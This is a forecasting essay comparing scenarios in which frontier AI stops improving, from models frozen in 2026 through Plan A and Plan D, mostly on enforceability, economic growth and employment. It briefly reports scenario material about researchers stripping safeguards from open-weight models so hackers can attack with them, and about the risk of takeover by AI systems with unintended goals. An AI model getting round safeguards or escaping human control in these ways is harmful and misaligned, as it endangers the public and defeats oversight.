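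In disagreements about enforcement, Kokotajlo sees a link between how hard a halt is to enforce and how dangerous it would be to go without one. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest data centres could do it in months, so the world would be in extreme danger without an agreement. If even the largest data centres would need years, hidden clusters matter much less and a halt is easier to enforce. This link holds only if the hidden clusters and the largest data centres have the same algorithms. That condition is a particular problem for a permanent freeze, because a secret project that makes any progress at all will eventually overtake a frontier that stands still.

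### Political will over ten years

Arms agreements show how long governments keep promises like these. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was still in force half a century after countries signed it, although North Korea left and built weapons. A halt on AI might not survive a similar defection, because rivals would want to match any country that trained a better model.

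An agreement would also have to divide power between the United States and China, which both fear losing it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a shared danger does not settle which country keeps the technological lead. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

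But rivalry between the two countries may be weaker than these arguments assume. AI could upset the balance of power inside each country well before superintelligence arrived. Many Republicans remember a decade of disputes over social media censorship and fear AI that works against them, while many Democrats fear the power of a few technology billionaires. China's leaders value stability highly and would not welcome a tool that helped citizens organise. Even during the Cold War, Americans often cared more about civil rights and Vietnam than about outpacing the Soviet Union. On this view, each government might restrain AI for domestic reasons, and a treaty backed by popular national laws would be harder to abandon.

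American opinion in 2026 lends this some support, since majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast. That concern could fade during a long stop, however. Voters who had grown used to the same models over eight years might see less reason to forgo better medicines or faster growth. Four American presidential elections fall between the end of 2026 and the end of 2040, and any winner could decide that the danger had passed.

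A halt with a 93% chance of surviving each year would have only about a 50% chance of lasting from 2030 to 2040. A technical ceiling could be more likely to last, because no politician can repeal it, but a single discovery would end it. The later a stop that began in 2030 ended, the more compute the same budget would buy: about twice as much as in 2030 if it ended in 2032, and about 21 times as much if it ended in 2039. If it ended in 2039, the ordinary decade beforehand would give people little warning of what 2040 would bring.

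## How this 2040 compares with scenarios of transformative AI

Even if frontier AI still hadn't improved by 2040, the same models could lead to different outcomes. Two organisations have published scenarios in which AI progress levels off, and each organisation describes a calm version and a turbulent one.

### What separates a calm plateau from a turbulent one

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to test their policies. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, few organisations make much use of AI, the economy gains very little, job losses stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, adoption is much wider and the economy gains modestly, but job losses are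 considerable and security measures are less effective.

Open Frontier and Slow Burn have about the same AI capability but differ in who can use the models and what users do with them. The office rated each future on six uncertainties, and Open Frontier stands out for how widely models are available, though it does poorly on security and on cooperation between countries. A world in which nearly everyone can afford frontier models therefore looks more like Open Frontier than Slow Burn. Slow Burn might also turn into Open Frontier after 2030, because slow adopters would have another ten years of falling prices to catch up.

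The office left out any new action by the British government so that officials could try out their own policies. Open Frontier therefore shows cheap AI without a new government response. The defences described earlier, such as DNA screening and checks on payments, could reduce some of its harms.

The plateau scenario in *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, depends on a single training run. By late 2026 good data and investment are running short. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one last run with five times the compute of any public model.

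In the ending called A Bright Winter, the new model is only slightly more reliable than the old ones. AI shares plunge and many start-ups close, but cheap open models keep spreading and most people have time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check AI's advice, and large companies defend themselves against a rise in cybercrime. In Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds. Four months later, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. Researchers get past the safeguards by December 2027, and hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. Governments ban the publication of large models, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation.

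This pair is less informative about open access than the British pair, because the models in Decentralised Mayhem are better as well as more widely available. The scenario describes a plateau that ends with one more jump in capability, and a stop in December 2026 would come after a jump of that kind. Özcan and colleagues assumed that the models of 2026 would still struggle with basic reasoning, whereas the open-weight GLM-5.3 can already build some sophisticated cyberattacks, though it fails at most complete attacks. Models frozen in 2026 would therefore start closer to the turbulent ending than the scenario's dates suggest.

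In its summary of the study *The future of AI*, the Centre claims that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" and that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist changes to work and culture. The second point may be true, but the first is hard to reconcile with A Bright Winter, in which people by 2029 increasingly regard AI as just another tool. That world has had a stock market crash and a good deal of new software, but its institutions still work, and it would probably pass the four tests of business as usual set out at the start. The Centre is right if business as usual means that offices, schools and newspapers carry on as they did in 2025. It doesn't follow that growth leaves its historical range or that most adults stop earning a living from work.

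### Would a change the size of the internet be ordinary?

Kokotajlo predicts that AI would bring a change as big as the internet even if progress halted. He told 80,000 Hours that the next 20 years would still look "extremely cyberpunk", though this was a guess. Mollick made a similar point about weaker models in 2025. AEI, an American think tank, quotes him as writing that AI could stop at the level of that year's best models and still bring a decade of major changes in medicine, law, education and programming.

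Kokotajlo's comparison seems roughly right in size for output. The decade of faster productivity growth that began in 1995 left American output per hour about 15% higher than the old trend would have. The earlier projection for models frozen in December 2026, with people finding new uses throughout, puts 2040 output 13–15% above a path without AI. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the rise after 1995 came from computers in general, not only the internet.

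A change of that size fits easily within ordinary growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2040 people would be so rich that the debts worrying economists at the time would seem trivial. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the American economy has since grown by more than 3.5% only in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

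Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* gives a similar picture. In its AI Breakthrough scenario, world growth averages close to 3% in the 2030s, compared with 2.4% in its baseline, and the extra growth fades as adoption nears saturation.

The internet also left most people in work, although it shrank some occupations. American newspapers employed less than half as many journalists in 2020 as in 2008. Courts, elections and tax offices kept working, even as political campaigns and the news changed greatly. The years in which the internet spread were business as usual by the tests for growth, work and institutions.

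They didn't feel that way to everyone, partly because output statistics leave out much of the internet's benefit to people. In surveys by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, though most people pay nothing for them. Hypothetical answers like these are unreliable, but even a tenth of that would be a large benefit that hardly appears in measured output.

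The comparison with the internet needs care because the internet mostly moved information between people. An accountant with a faster connection still did the accounts, but AI can do some of them itself. The same gain in output could therefore hurt workers more, which is why labour's share of income falls in the projection for frozen 2026 models.

On the other hand, the internet kept improving for 20 years, from slow telephone connections to video on a phone, and frozen models would not. Part of Kokotajlo's revolution would also come after 2040, which is only 14 years away. The first popular web browser was released in 1993, and 14 years later Apple had just begun to sell the iPhone. AI should spread faster than the web did, since people already own the devices they need to use it.

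### A stop at the level of top experts

The AI Futures Project's Plan A shows how much the effects of a stop depend on when it comes. In that scenario, developers pause in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field. By then companies in many countries have similar models, and they keep making copies. From 2035 to 2040, frontier models don't improve and people all over the world can use them, as this report assumes, yet the economy roughly doubles every year.

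The scenario's figures have changed since its release in July, so it matters which version one quotes. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the version online on 4 October 2026. In that version:

- Real output grows by about 50% in 2032.
- The share of work done by AI and robots, weighted by its economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035.
- The employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.
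- A citizens' dividend pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars.

In July, 80,000 Hours instead put growth at about 85% in 2032–33 and the share of Americans in work at only 8% by 2036–37. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The differences are large, but in every version few people work and growth is far outside its historical range.

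Kokotajlo's explanation for such growth is that AI at this level amounts to a second population of workers. The human population grows by a percent or two a year. The artificial one grows as fast as factories can turn out chips and robots, which he expects to be a doubling once or twice a year. Suppose the number of human workers stays constant while the artificial workforce doubles every year, and let $a$ be its size as a multiple of the human workforce. Over the next year the total workforce grows by

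$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

If the artificial workforce starts at 1% of the human one, growth looks ordinary at first and then takes off.

| Years since the start | Artificial workers per 100 human workers | Growth of the total workforce over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% |

Extra workers only add this much to output if they have enough equipment, energy and materials. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of an economy in which machines can do all the work, including making more machines. In the simplest of these, output $Y$ is proportional to the stock of machines $K$, and the economy grows at a constant rate even if technology never improves:

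$$g = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people reinvest and $\delta$ is the share of machines that wears out each year.

The equation shows how demanding Plan A's growth is. In a rich country today, equipment, including buildings and roads, is worth very roughly three times a year's output. If people reinvested half of all output and 5% of the equipment wore out each year, the economy would grow by about 12% a year. To double every year with the same reinvestment and a fifth of the equipment wearing out, it would have to produce 2.4 times the value of its equipment each year, about seven times today's ratio.

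A single robot that cost $20,000 and did the work of someone paid $50,000 would produce 2.5 times its own value in a year. It is less clear whether a billion robots could each do the same, since each new robot would be worth less if land, metals or electricity ran short.

This process could not start with frozen 2026 models, because people would still have to do most of the work, including nearly all building and repair. Those models might affect 41% of work by 2040. If an economy combines its tasks in fixed proportions, fully automating that share raises output at most 1.7-fold. The limit is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises output the most, and Plan A's AI and robots can do nearly all of them.

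### Objections to Plan A's economics

Many readers who took superintelligence seriously still rejected these growth figures. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, said in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that he objected to the economics more than the technology. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis argued that even 50% growth over five years, or about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States.

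The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a more specific objection from Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Krier thinks the model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and well integrated into organisations. It then assumes that these robots can reproduce the economy's equipment by themselves. The project replied that Krier had ignored its detailed arguments for fast adoption. That may be a fair complaint about the debate, but the growth figures depend on the step Krier questioned. In the equation above, slow or unreliable robots mean a low $Y/K$, and growth of 12% instead of 100%.

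The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect weak links to hold growth back for a long time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their estimate that AI will make output only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by then in their fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because he expects automation sooner. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked experts to suppose that AI progressed fast enough to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They still forecast growth of only about 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

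Part of this disagreement is about what people imagine AI will be able to do. Kokotajlo says that 50% growth sounds fantastical to people who picture more copies of today's Claude, and he may be right that some of the surveyed experts pictured something like that. Assuming that AI can do "many" tasks is much weaker than assuming it can do the work of every profession. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* tried to separate the two cases by comparing a "Tool World", in which AI assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it works autonomously. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, but the median difference was only 2.6 points, because a few simulations with enormous growth pull up the average. So autonomy alone doesn't usually produce anything like Plan A.

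Another critic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, finds the scenario implausible. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes him as seeing a sharp divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, don't. This is a weaker objection to the growth figures, because Plan A's boom happens before superintelligence. The boom requires AI as good as the best people, and many robots.

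Growth of 100% a year would be unstable even if it were possible. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a country growing 150% a year while its rival grows 100%. If they started level, the first would be nine times as large after ten years and could easily overpower the second. In the scenario, governments therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for chips and robots. Permit income pays for the dividend, but most of it stays in the countries that make the rules. In the October version, people outside the United States receive an average of $9,000 in 2035, less than a hundredth of what an American receives.

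### The scenarios side by side

In Plan D, the race that the AI Futures Project expects if nobody slows down, AI takes over programming in early 2030, matches top experts in every field by the end of that year and becomes superintelligent in early 2031. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with unintended goals on this path, compared with 72% under Plan A. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) describes a more gradual change, in which white-collar work ends during the 2030s and the economy moves towards being run by robots.

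The table compares these futures with one in which frontier AI stops improving in December 2026. Only Plan A includes reversibility as an explicit aim, so the last column's entries for the other rows are judgements.

| Scenario | Capability | Growth | Employment | Main danger | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models frozen in December 2026 | Software tasks that take a person a week, half the time | About 3% a year to 2040 | Most adults work | Biological misuse, attacks on old systems | Published models stay in use |
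| Slow Burn (2030) | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Very small gain | Losses in certain sectors | Few, since security mostly works | High, since few organisations rely on AI |
| Open Frontier (2030) | Same as Slow Burn | Modest gain | Considerable losses | Misuse of widely available models | Low |
| A Bright Winter (2029) | Useful but narrow tools | Crash, then recovery | Most people have time to adapt | Collapse of AI investment | Fairly high |
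| Decentralised Mayhem (2029) | Reliable agents that anyone can run | – | – | Automated hacking, loss of trust | Low |
| Plan A, October version | Top expert in every field from 2035 | About 50% in 2032 | 17% in 2038 | Loss of control, collapse of the deal | Governments can destroy new data centres, but not easily restore old jobs |
| Plan D | Superintelligence in 2031 | – | – | Loss of control, war | Probably none |

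Much of the difference in danger among the plateau scenarios comes from how widely people can access AI. Growth and employment change far more if AI becomes able to do nearly everything people do. Some scenarios fall between those cases, such as the 10% growth in 2035 that Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discuss, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which growth reaches about 15%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so a world with frozen 2026 models is unlikely to reach it through adoption alone.

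The date of the stop could therefore matter more than anything people did afterwards. Limits on spending seem most likely to slow progress between 2029 and 2035. If Plan D's dates are roughly right, AI would reach the level of top experts near the start of that period. The world would then have excellent programming agents if progress stopped in January 2030, and AI that could do almost any desk job if it stopped that December. Many forecasters expect AI to take much longer to reach that level. If they are right, a stop at any time between 2029 and 2035 could still leave most jobs to people.

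Hamamoto notes that the AI Futures Project expects usable inference to roughly double under Plan S, the shutdown plan, as data centres switch from training to serving customers. The project's members are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, and a restart would then be dangerous. They don't expect Plan A to be very durable either. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they put the chance that Plan A's deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

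### Can any plateau be permanent?

Over much longer periods, steady growth looks like the exception. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has sped up considerably over the past 10,000 years. Whether to expect steady growth or further acceleration therefore depends on which period one extrapolates from.

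Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive economic growth above 30% a year this century. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only every 50 years or so, which is growth of about 1.4% a year.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* that growth at today's rate must eventually end. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its current size. The galaxy contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concluded that growth must speed up, slow to almost nothing or collapse, and that people now live in a very unusual period. His argument counts against endless business as usual, but it allows for a world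 that stops growing and stays that way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed that possibility in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He sorted long-run futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau at or somewhat above humanity's present level, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human lives or abilities. He doubted that a plateau could last indefinitely, because the chance that humanity has at some point gone extinct or become posthuman can only rise with time.

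If the chance of leaving a plateau is 1% a year, the plateau has an 87% chance of lasting 14 years but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. Bostrom's plateau is also much broader than a halt in AI, since it would require medicine, energy and every other technology to level off too. Bostrom's and Karnofsky's arguments are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary world could last for ever, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could last until 2040.
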